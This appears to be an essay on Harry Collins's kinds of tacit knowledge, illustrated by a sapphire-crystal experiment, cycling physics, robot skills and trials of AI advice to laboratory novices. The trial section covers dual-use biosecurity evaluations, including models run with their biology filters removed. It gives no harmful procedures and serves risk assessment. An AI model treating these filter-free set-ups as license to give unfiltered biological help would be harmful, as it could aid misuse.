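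Much of what the Glasgow team learned by watching Checkhov would look trivial on paper. They used to accept a value of Q if a morning's runs kept producing it, whereas he made tiny changes for days before he believed it. They pumped air out for two and a half hours before each run, but he took half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum because most runs were only exploratory. They hung the crystal on long threads like those planned for the detectors, but he used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He kept readjusting the clamp, and he used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used.

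He also greased the thread. The Moscow group's book had mentioned this, and even suggested pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. Too little grease makes the thread stick and slip against the crystal, and too much makes the crystal wobble. One method was to hang the crystal first in a thicker thread rubbed with lard, which left a faint ring of grease for the fine thread to sit in. A Glasgow physicist looked at such a ring after a slightly disappointing run and judged that there hadn't been quite enough. The other method was to run the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. This worked reliably for some members of the group, but others had skin that was too dry.

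Collins classes the pumping time and the thread length as concealed knowledge or mismatched salience. People don't usually put such details in a paper, and nobody was necessarily hiding them. The care needed with the clamp is ostensive knowledge, while the greasing is partly ostensive, partly mismatched salience and partly unrecognised. He found nothing in the exchange of the same kind as the ability to speak a native language, since both groups already shared the general culture of physics. The greasing required a trained eye, and having the right skin helped, so it might also be partly somatic.

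It is hard to judge how much of the twenty-year delay came from missing know-how, and Collins attributes only some of it to that. Checkhov brought a different crystal on his last visit, so better sapphire may have helped. But the team got a similar result with an American-grown crystal, and one member later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Moscow result independently, using tungsten wire. So a visit was a good way to get the missing knowledge, but not the only one.

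### Why there is always more of it

Once somebody notices what matters, the details can become explicit quite fast. In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov hung a similar sapphire cylinder from wires of four lengths and tabulated the results. Without grease, Q rose from 1 × 10⁷ at 35.5 mm to 1 × 10⁸ at 37.5 mm, then fell to 2.9 × 10⁷ at 38 mm. A formula for how much energy the wire absorbs gave 37 mm as the best length. Greasing the contact improved Q at every length, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5. A reader learns how long to make the wire and why to grease it, but not how much grease to use, since the table specifies only a layer.

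Collins argues that any piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once. People will go on keeping secrets, and experts, like the host with the sticking door, can't list everything a newcomer might need to know. Scientists would also need a complete science before they could recognise every detail that matters.

Progress also replaces old details with new ones. According to Mitrofanov and colleagues, sapphire is unsuitable for detector mirrors at room temperature, because it expands too much when it warms and loses energy that way. Detectors that run at very low temperatures do use it. Their noise depends on the quality of the sapphire fibres that hold the mirrors and on how well people can bond the fibres in place. The Moscow know-how about pork fat and silk had barely spread when physicists needed this new know-how, and the old presumably doesn't help much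 with the new.

Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) retells the sapphire story under a line that calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". The text itself is less dismissive. It defines tacit knowledge as know-how that passes only by direct contact, and gives the greasing as its example. The example is a poor one because the Moscow book had already mentioned the grease, and the editorial itself explains the nose trick in one sentence. The editorial also treats grease from the nose and ear as the whole solution, although lard worked as well and patience probably mattered more.

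Nature is right, though, that secrets and omissions for lack of space are the easiest problems to fix, and that the hard ones are details whose importance neither teacher nor pupil realises. It mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques, and researchers who argue that communications technology is spreading tacit knowledge through the life sciences. These are good reasons to expect relational knowledge to become less of an obstacle for established techniques, but they apply less to techniques that scientists are still working out, because people can't share what they haven't yet noticed.

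### What a machine could pick up in a laboratory

A language model trained on everything in print in 1998 would have learned about the pork fat but probably not about the patience. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue more generally in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new scientific knowledge takes shape mostly in conversation within small groups of experts, and that some of it gets into writing later, but "never all of it". They conclude that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to that conversation. For relational knowledge, "do not currently" seems the better description, because a laboratory could close part of the gap by recording its meetings and giving a model the transcripts. Letting the model ask questions would also help with mismatched salience, because it could ask many questions about details such as clamps that a person might be embarrassed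 to ask, though it would still have to identify the clamp as something to ask about.

Laboratory records contain much that papers leave out. After the Glasgow group found that skin differs from person to person, its notebooks carried entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease", and a program that compared those entries with the measured Q could have worked out whose ear to use. Researchers have begun building tools for such material. *Notes2Skills* (2026) turns laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents and takes account of how certain each instruction is. But people write down only what they think might matter, and before anyone suspected that skin made a difference, they had no reason to record whose it was.

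Collins suggests that papers should also record how hard an experiment was, by stating how many runs it took before it first succeeded and how many it takes now. A reader, human or machine, would then know whether twenty failures mean that the claim is false or that it is too early to give up. The Glasgow group learned this from Checkhov in person, but they could have learned it from one line in a paper.

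Video is the obvious channel for knowledge that people have to show. Filming can reveal things that the people involved had missed, as it did for the doctors and patients in the study that Henry describes in the Polanyi Society's journal. Unlike written records, it can also capture a habit before anyone knows that the habit matters, if the camera is pointing the right way. A film of Checkhov would have shown the thread passing behind his ear, but a viewer or a model might not have picked this out from everything else he did that week.

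*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that works directly from raw observations, not just text about them, at every stage of research from ideas to the finished paper. It completed 36 demonstration projects across five groups of disciplines, and comparisons with and without direct perception showed that perception was decisive. This is encouraging for machines' ability to acquire ostensive knowledge, although interpreting observations is different from learning a technique by watching someone do it.

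*LabInstruct* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. It tested eight leading video-generation models on making instructional videos of laboratory procedures. The scenes and objects often looked right, but the models left out steps, put them in the wrong order or hid the crucial action from view. They did worst on long procedures. A model might fail at making such videos and still learn well from real ones, but the failures suggest that these models have learned what laboratory work looks like better than which actions it depends on.

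Secrets are a problem for any of these channels, because an owner who won't tell a visitor something won't give a machine notebooks and film of it either. Collins noted in the 1970s that visitors to rival laboratories probably followed an etiquette that let them remember what they saw but not photograph it. An AI system that records everything it sees would break that rule on any visit. People may be even less willing to teach a system that could make their skills less valuable. Without the owner's help, a machine would have to infer concealed knowledge from what the owner has published or built, or rediscover it by experiment.

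Experiment is also the only way to learn details that nobody has recognised and no camera has recorded. AI systems already run some laboratory equipment. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes agents that carry out X-ray experiments and learn from the scientists they work with. Experts first gave the system their written rules of thumb for scanning and analysis. This made some relational knowledge explicit in advance, and corrections on the job could supply more as gaps appeared.

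*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports an AI agent that turns a scientist's plain-language request into a procedure for an automated laboratory. The agent gets the procedure right on the first attempt 97% of the time, which would save a lot of programming. But the three laboratories in the test were simulations, and a simulation contains only the details its builders knew about. A simulated sapphire crystal, for example, would respond to skin grease only if someone had already discovered that skin grease mattered.

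In a real laboratory the machine could make that discovery itself, but slowly. With Checkhov's shorter pumping time, a run takes about 75 minutes of pumping and perhaps another 20 of measurement, so one apparatus running continuously could manage about fifteen runs a day, whereas the chess programs learned from millions of games. Several sets of apparatus would speed things up, and a machine that understood the physics would not need to try changes at random. It would also persist as Checkhov did from the start, provided that someone had told it not to trust the first morning's results.

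## Somatic tacit knowledge: what bodies can do

Balancing on a bicycle is somatic knowledge, and learning it takes practice. Even complete instructions help a child far less than they would have helped the Glasgow physicists, who could have been told most of what they were missing once somebody noticed it. Collins still thinks engineers can build somatic skills into machines. Robots that now run, rally and perform surgery give his view a good deal of support, although handling ordinary objects in ordinary houses has proved harder.

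### Limits and affordances

Collins divides somatic tacit knowledge into limits and affordances. A somatic limit is a feature of human bodies or brains, such as slow reactions, that stops people from using a correct explanation of a skill. Human senses impose limits too. Henry, writing for the Polanyi Society, imagines a patient whose rash comes and goes with small changes in her temperature and antibody levels. She can't tell her doctor exactly when it started, because nobody can feel their antibodies, but a machine could measure and record both.

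A somatic affordance is something a body can do because of its materials and shape. Engineers may understand it but be unable to reproduce it with the materials they have. For example, human tendons may have just the right stretch and stickiness for controlling a limb, which a motor with a steel cable may lack.

Collins explains the point with a sieve. Suppose a machine that measures stones had to do the sieve's job. If the stones are round and the sieve would get a long enough shake, the machine only has to compare each stone's width with the width of the holes. If the stones are long and thin, many that could fit through a sieve will stay on top, because they rarely reach a hole end first. The machine would then have to calculate the effects of friction, the vigour of the shaking and the way each stone was facing, whereas the sieve sorts the stones without calculating anything.

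He thinks that the brain may also rely on such physical shortcuts. In an example he takes from the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney, someone looking for a short network of roads between several towns puts a pin for each town between two sheets of clear plastic, dips them in soapy water and lifts them out. The film that forms between the pins marks out a network almost at once, whereas a computer needs vastly more steps as the number of towns grows. But the film's network may not be the shortest possible.

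A faster computer can overcome a somatic limit but does little about an affordance, for which engineers need a better material or another way to get the same result. Collins regards this as a practical difficulty and compares it to making a Moon rocket out of ice, which is possible in principle but almost hopeless in practice.

### Polanyi's rule and what riders do

Polanyi's formula for staying upright, that the radius of the curve should be proportional to v²/α, leaves out a constant. The standard relation is

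r = v²/(g tan θ),

where r is the radius of the turn, v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean from upright and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. It comes from two effects that have to cancel. If the bicycle and rider have mass m, centred a distance h from the tyres, gravity tips them over with a turning force of mgh sin θ. Riding in a curve pushes them back up with a turning force of (mv²/r)h cos θ. Setting the two equal gives the formula, and m and h drop out, so it is the same for a child and a heavy adult.

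At 5 m/s (18 km/h) and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is 25/(9.8 × 0.176), or about 14.5 m. Doubling the speed increases it to 58 m, while doubling the lean instead reduces it to about 7 m. At small angles tan θ is nearly equal to the angle in radians, so Polanyi's simpler version is off by about 1% at 10 degrees.

The formula describes a rider who is already in a steady turn. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, objects that Polanyi took it for a rule riders actually follow. He cites a 1988 study by Doyle, who looked at the marks that wet bicycle tyres left on dry ground. When riders entered a turn quickly, the front wheel first pointed briefly away from it. That moves the wheels out from under the rider, so the bicycle leans into the turn before the rider steers that way. Most riders believe they just turn the handlebars in the direction they want to go.

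Gourlay says Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists keep their balance. This goes too far, since steering towards a fall does correct it and Polanyi's formula is sound for a steady turn. But a robot given only the formula would have no method for starting a corner, a part of the skill that Polanyi left unexplained and that can be discovered by experimenting with a wet tyre.

Some of the skill of riding comes from the bicycle itself. At the right speed, certain riderless bicycles steer into a fall and stay upright. This makes it easier to believe, as Doyle suggested, that there may be no need to suppose riders follow unspoken rules.

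Knowing the rule may not help, even when the rule is very simple. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes how welders gave Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist who makes science videos, a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. He knew exactly what they had changed but still couldn't ride it, and neither could anyone else who tried. Learning to ride it took him about eight months of practice. A robot that steered by a formula would need only a change of sign in the formula.

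### Cycling on the Moon

The title of Collins' 2007 article *Bicycling on the Moon* refers to a cyclist who might fall slowly enough there to follow instructions. He concludes, according to the abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, that somatic limits have "no consequences for encoding knowledge into machines".

In the 2010 book, Collins moves the cyclist to a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where she could learn to ride by reading. When she starts to tip, she looks in a booklet and follows its instructions for adjusting the handlebars, as if assembling flat-pack furniture. He says she could also learn this way on Earth if her brain and body worked a million or so times faster.

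An asteroid would give a cyclist more time than the Moon to follow instructions for balancing. If an unsteered bicycle falls like a post with all its weight a metre above the ground, a lean of 1 degree grows to 10 degrees in about one second on Earth. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, this takes about 2.3 seconds, which might be long enough to obey a shout of "left a bit" but not to look anything up. For it to take a minute, gravity would have to be about 4,000 times weaker than on Earth. A rocky asteroid with gravity that weak would be some 7 km across, and a cyclist who went faster than about 3 m/s would leave the ground.

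Weak gravity also makes a bicycle harder to steer. At 5 m/s and a lean of 10 degrees, the turn on the Moon would have a radius of about 87 m. Making the 14.5 m turn at the same speed would take a lean of about 47 degrees, and the tyres would have to grip sideways with more force than the bicycle and rider weigh there. We Love Cycling's *What's it like to cycle on the moon* (2019) describes an experiment in which a team led by a Dr Ruina built a bicycle to imitate a complete lack of gravity, with sprung training wheels that let people lean without toppling. The rider could lean into a curve but couldn't steer, because without gravity nobody can control lean and direction separately.

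These complications weaken the example more than the argument. The version with a faster rider keeps Earth's gravity and avoids all of them. The remaining claim is that the obstacle lies in human reaction times, which a robot needn't share.

Collins makes the same argument about chess. If grandmasters had no clock and lived long enough to spend a hundred years on each move, they could search as far ahead as a computer does. He thinks they would then play that way, because it would win them more games.

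### Typing

Collins suggests an experiment in which a skilled touch typist tries to write out the three rows of letters on paper without looking at a keyboard. He expects most typists to fail, and he failed himself, although his fingers were finding the right keys as he wrote the book.

Typists also differ in how they type. Skilled copy typists can type nonsense about as fast as sense. Collins types his own thoughts quite accurately but finds nonsense almost impossible to copy, because the words have to pass through his head first. He says of human typists' limits, "that's just us". A machine could scan a clearly printed page and type it out again without knowing the words or having fingers.

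Collins accepts that attention can help with some skills. People get through a tongue-twister about a pheasant plucker by attending closely to every word, and he guesses that high-board diving is similar. Some skills are also learned without starting from rules. People learning to cycle start by falling off rather than by following rules for balance, whereas the learner drivers described by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart start with rules and later leave them behind.

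Thornton's objection aside, the typing argument works because anyone can check the result without asking how the typist produced it. The argument is less helpful with affordances, because telling an engineer that a human fingertip is "just us" doesn't help a gripper pick up a coin.

### Whether skilled bodies improvise

Typing the same letter a thousand times involves very little surprise, but a fighter must handle blows that nobody has thrown at him before. Collins' answer to Lowney about the baseball bat explains why some moves don't count as right, but not how the fighter's arm gets to the right place in time.

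Research on movement suggests that the body doesn't work by replaying stored movements. If it did, new blows would be a serious problem. Gourlay reports that experienced athletes running up to a jump vary their steps considerably from one attempt to the next. Moving an arm involves 2,600 separately adjustable muscle units, by a conservative estimate. The joints alone can move in seven independent ways. Nobody uses all of these identically twice, even when the movement looks the same.

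Researchers have disagreed about how the body coordinates movement. An early theory held that the brain compares each movement with a memory of successful ones and corrects the difference, but many movements in sport finish before any correction could arrive. Later theories held that the brain prepares a program in advance, but this left open where it would store so many programs. By the 1990s, many researchers thought that coordination arises largely from the physics of the limbs and their surroundings, without any central program. On this view, people change from walking to running at a certain speed because of how their bodies are built. But race walkers train themselves to resist the change, and Gourlay notes that the approach has no clear theory of learning.

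If the physical view is even partly right, some of a fighter's skill may not be stored anywhere as a rule that an interviewer or a brain scanner could extract. This is a problem for machines like the paint-spraying robots Collins mentions, which only replay the recorded movements of a worker's arm. It matters much less for a robot that practises with its own limbs, because it can find movements that suit its own build. Bodily improvisation therefore seems to be a reason to let machines learn rather than evidence that they can't.

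### What robots can do

In his 2010 book, Collins discusses robots that play sport mostly as a future possibility. He expected a football-playing machine to be very hard to build, even if it could ignore the other 21 players, because the human body and brain are made of special materials. Researchers have since tested robots on several comparable skills.

Balancing on two wheels was among the easier bodily skills for machines to acquire. The Japanese company Murata showed a small robot riding a bicycle in 2005. It used a spinning disc in its body, which human cyclists don't have, to stay upright even when stopped. More recently, the RAI Institute, an American robotics laboratory, built a riderless bicycle that learned in simulation to ride, hop and balance on the spot.

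Racket sports require quick reactions to an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and just over half the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. It couldn't serve, so the researchers changed the rules. Sony's robot Ace, described in *Nature* in 2026, played by the official rules and won three of five matches against elite players. It lost both matches against professionals in that trial, though Sony later reported wins over professionals. Ace tracks the ball through cameras placed around the court, which gives it an advantage over its opponents. Engineers at ETH Zurich gave a four-legged robot its own cameras and a badminton racket, and in 2025 reported rallies of up to ten shots with a person.

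These robots return shots they have never faced in exactly that form. They do what Lowney's fighter does, at least in getting the arm to the right place.

Robots have improved fastest at running. At the Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. The robots ran on a separate course from the humans, and people steered many of the entrants by remote control, though the winner steered itself.

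A team led from Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that a robot had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal on all eight organs it was tested on. In this 17-step stage, the robot places clips on a duct and an artery and cuts between them. The robot had learned from recordings of people doing the same work. It was slower than a surgeon, and the organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

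Household work is less spectacular and in some ways harder. The American company Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Practice on the job, with people correcting mistakes, had more than doubled their speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. The company's earlier model could tidy kitchens it had never seen, after training in about a hundred different places. But in some homes it couldn't manage unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm could block its view of a spill, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

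Such errors compound over long tasks. If a robot gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. In a 2025 competition on 50 simulated household chores, many of them several minutes long, the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

Touch is the clearest case of a missing affordance. The surgical robot and the laundry-folding robots worked from camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch in their grippers. A person looking for keys at the bottom of a bag relies almost entirely on touch. Cameras can partly make up for this, since a robot can see cloth stretch when it pulls, but they can't show how firmly a hidden object is stuck.

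People also do work that is easy to overlook. In a 2007 study, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins baked bread with and without a home bread machine and found that the machine reproduced only a few of the baker's actions. It worked because its users did the rest and because its designers had rearranged the job around it. A robot's success rate likewise doesn't reflect the work of the people who laid out the instruments or put the laundry within reach.

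Even so, these results favour Collins's view that machines can in principle acquire bodily skills. Engineers let machines with different bodies reach the result in their own way, as computers had done in chess, without reproducing tendons or explaining how a surgeon's hands work. The remaining failures with drawers and hidden objects look like problems of sensing, materials and training, and nobody has identified a bodily skill that a machine could never have.

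### With a body and without one

A disembodied learner can acquire the explanation of a bodily skill and still be unable to perform it. It could read about Doyle's wet tyres and tell a cyclist something true about her riding that she would deny. It could also pass on what Collins and two colleagues call second-order measures of skill, which guide someone learning the skill without describing the movements. They watched a veterinary surgeon search a ferret for its uterus, fail to find it, and close the wound after six attempts. Somebody who has never held a scalpel could still pass on the useful advice to search about half a dozen times and then stop. It is also useful for a beginner to know that cycling takes an afternoon to learn and the piano takes years, because they might otherwise give up.

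Besides coaching, such a learner can write the program that balances a robot, or practise on a simulated bicycle until it has a method that works. The badminton robot learned its strokes in simulation before it hit a real shuttlecock. Much of the learning can happen without a body if the simulation is accurate enough. Simulations of hard objects in flight are good, but those of wet tissue and crumpled cloth are worse, so learning to handle these materials still requires corrections from a real body. Typing doesn't raise this problem, because a program can produce text without pressing any keys.

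A robot that learns can acquire somatic skill in the full sense, one skill at a time and within the limits of its sensors and motors. Like a person, it has to practise, and this need for experience is what makes such skill tacit in people. But once one robot has learned to fold a shirt, its owner can copy the program to every robot of the same design. A surgeon can't copy her skill to an apprentice, even over years of training. Robots with different arms or grippers will usually need more practice, because the first robot partly learned how to use its own body.

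## Trials of AI advice to novices in the laboratory

A language model can tell a person how to fold a shirt, even though it can't fold one itself. If a beginner mainly lacks relational knowledge, a model that has absorbed that knowledge from text could pass it on, and the beginner could do the physical work and the practising. In 2025 two groups of researchers tested this by having people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory, half with AI and half without. In the larger trial, AI helped less than most experts had expected, and only part of the shortfall had to do with tacit knowledge.

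### Troubleshooting on paper

The high expectations came largely from written tests. In a troubleshooting test, specialists describe an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model must work out why or suggest a remedy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

Whether AI could troubleshoot better than experts on written tests depended on the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for two such tests. On 350 virology questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about common laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added, every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

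Written tests also leave out much of what a person sees at the bench. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a virology test with 279 questions, of which 172 need images. The model's developers used only the other 107, and say the test measures practical knowledge rather than the ability to complete a project.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions,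 so those filters can't explain the results.

The novices had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training and four hours of general instruction in using AI, but no training in laboratory technique. They had a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, and had to find out for themselves what to do. They could attempt a task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

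The five tasks all used low-risk materials. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Planners' assumption (AI / internet only) |
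|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | – |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 58% / 53% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 85.5% / 58.5% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 63% / 42% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | – |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% / 18.8% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial expecting far more people to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

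After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence for a modest one.

The clearest sign that AI advice helped was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% against 62.5%), but the researchers made several comparisons and didn't adjust for that.

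People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps follow one another. A group that gets more people started on a task will usually stay ahead for several steps without further help.

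Some novices were better at this work than others. They had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so anyone who both produced a virus and assembled DNA had completed all the core tasks. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four in one group and five in the other did. A separate test of nonverbal reasoning also predicted who would succeed at growing cells, but how much people used the AI did not.

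### A pilot with ten people

In the other trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. They spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure, and could start again once if they failed.

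Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A laboratory analysis then found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other group. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large or larger in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

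Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot, but it meant people in both groups received some of the advice the trial was supposed to test.

Before the main trial, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Most people found the voice and video distracting and relied on the written instructions. The researchers say o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but its answers were sometimes so long that reading them slowed people down.

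The red button shows a limit to what a model can learn from text. Anyone who had used that machine could have said how to start it, so the missing knowledge was relational. A model trained on a thousand manuals may still have no information about which machine is on the bench, and if it gives a confident guess, a beginner may spend ten minutes looking for the button. A photograph of the control panel would often be enough, but 40% of the AI group in the larger trial never uploaded an image.

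### Why good answers did not help more

Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to convey by demonstration than in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This preference fits Collins' idea of ostensive knowledge and suggests that much of this knowledge was already available to anyone with internet access.

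However, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a teacher, even though this was the task that depended most obviously on those skills. The planners had been nearly right about this task, but they had assumed that 58.5% of the group would assemble DNA, and only 18% did.

To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them, which they could in principle have worked out entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong answers at this step. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

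*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. Sixty people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Twelve eventually succeeded. On those figures, nearly four in five people with a sound plan failed at the bench, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

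But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 31 of the 60 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, so they would have failed regardless of their manual skill. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or a third of the AI group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better with their hands. Still, much of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was bad advice, or a failure to get good advice, about something an expert could have written down. The other 17 people had a workable plan and failed anyway. Some may have lacked practice and others a small detail that nobody had mentioned, but the success rates don't show how many fell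 into each group.

Novices also had trouble framing questions for the AI. Someone whose bread hasn't risen may ask about yeast and not mention that she mixed the dough with boiling water, because she doesn't know it matters. This is mismatched salience again, with the model in the position of the expert who isn't in the room. The specialist who writes a question for a troubleshooting test has already done part of the work by choosing which facts to include. A novice has to notice those facts, describe them, and recognise when the answer is wrong.

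This may be why using AI more didn't reliably lead to success. People in the AI group sent 23 messages a day on average, but in the last week they thought AI had helped them less than they did in the second week. The internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. They may have imagined that it could identify problems they hadn't described.

Models can also miss what matters when no novice is involved. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step without telling them which evidence was important. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, give or take roughly seven or eight percentage points. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence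 hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge.

The benchmark is small, it comes from a company that works on this problem, and its criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decisions, which may not always have been the only good choices. The effect of the hints is still informative, because a hint, like a well-written question, directs the model's attention to the fact that matters. If the model needs a hint and the novice doesn't know enough to give one, neither can make up for what the other lacks.

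### Trained scientists and newer models

AI advice seems to work better when trained scientists carry it out. In late 2025 OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest changes to a routine DNA procedure. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how scientists carried out each suggestion and gave the results to the model, which then proposed another round. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reports a 79-fold gain in efficiency over the standard version, specific to that set-up. This shows that a model can give useful advice to people who can follow it competently and report accurately what happened. Because the figure compares two procedures, it doesn't show how much the scientists could have improved the standard one by themselves.

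The models in the novice trials are now old. Hong and colleagues' participants used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 for most of the study, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task and cope better with badly written questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026) that many biology test questions are no longer informative, but that models have recently improved most on the difficult questions thought to matter for real risks.

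Test designers are also trying to get closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental results, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity that people face at the bench. The tasks test whether a model can interpret a blurred or puzzling result, but a person still has to produce the result and show it to the model.

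Trials of stronger models with novices at the bench seem not to have been done yet, since Rodriguez and colleagues refer to them as future studies. Better models should reduce the planning errors and might prompt a confused beginner with more useful questions. They would help less when someone knows what to do but keeps contaminating the cells, although AI advice on growing cells seems to have reduced the number of attempts people needed.

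Forecasts of the results were too high for both groups. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the panel's estimates of biological risk moved closer together after its members saw the results and each other's forecasts. The panel also predicted that if a future repeat found AI making novices five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

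METR says the larger trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months. AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks the novices spent in the laboratory.

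## Collective tacit knowledge: what belongs to a society

Collective tacit knowledge is a society's sense of matters that depend on what its members think, such as how close is too close when standing next to a stranger on a bus. People in another city, or in the same city thirty years ago, might disagree about that distance. A novice growing cells can check under a microscope whether they are alive, because that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but she can't use an instrument to check whether she stood too close to someone. Collins regards collective tacit knowledge as the one kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can yet see how to put fully into words or machinery, so his case against intelligent machines depends mainly on it.

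Collins thinks Polanyi missed collective tacit knowledge when writing about cycling, because Polanyi's formula covers balance but not traffic. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins calls collective knowledge the "one real mystery left". People can't describe it or say in detail how they acquire it, and they can only "borrow" it. His example is language. No single speaker decides what counts as good English, since that depends on how English speakers as a whole change the language. A woman who leaves Lisbon at twenty and returns at sixty can still ride a bicycle, but even if she has forgotten nothing, her slang will be forty years old and she may address a waiter in an outdated way, because the language changed while she was away.

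### Why rules run out

The usual argument that nobody could write this knowledge down comes from Wittgenstein. Collins illustrates it in his 2010 book with the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". If someone specifies a distance of one metre, the rule fails on a crowded pavement and needs an exception for crowds. It also fails on an empty street at night, where a man walking three metres behind a woman he doesn't know is much too close. Another exception would let people rush up to a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus. Each exception brings in a new term, such as "crowded", and people need a further rule to recognise when it applies. Nobody can finish the list, yet most people walk down the street without difficulty, so Collins concludes that they must be using tacit knowledge to apply the rules.

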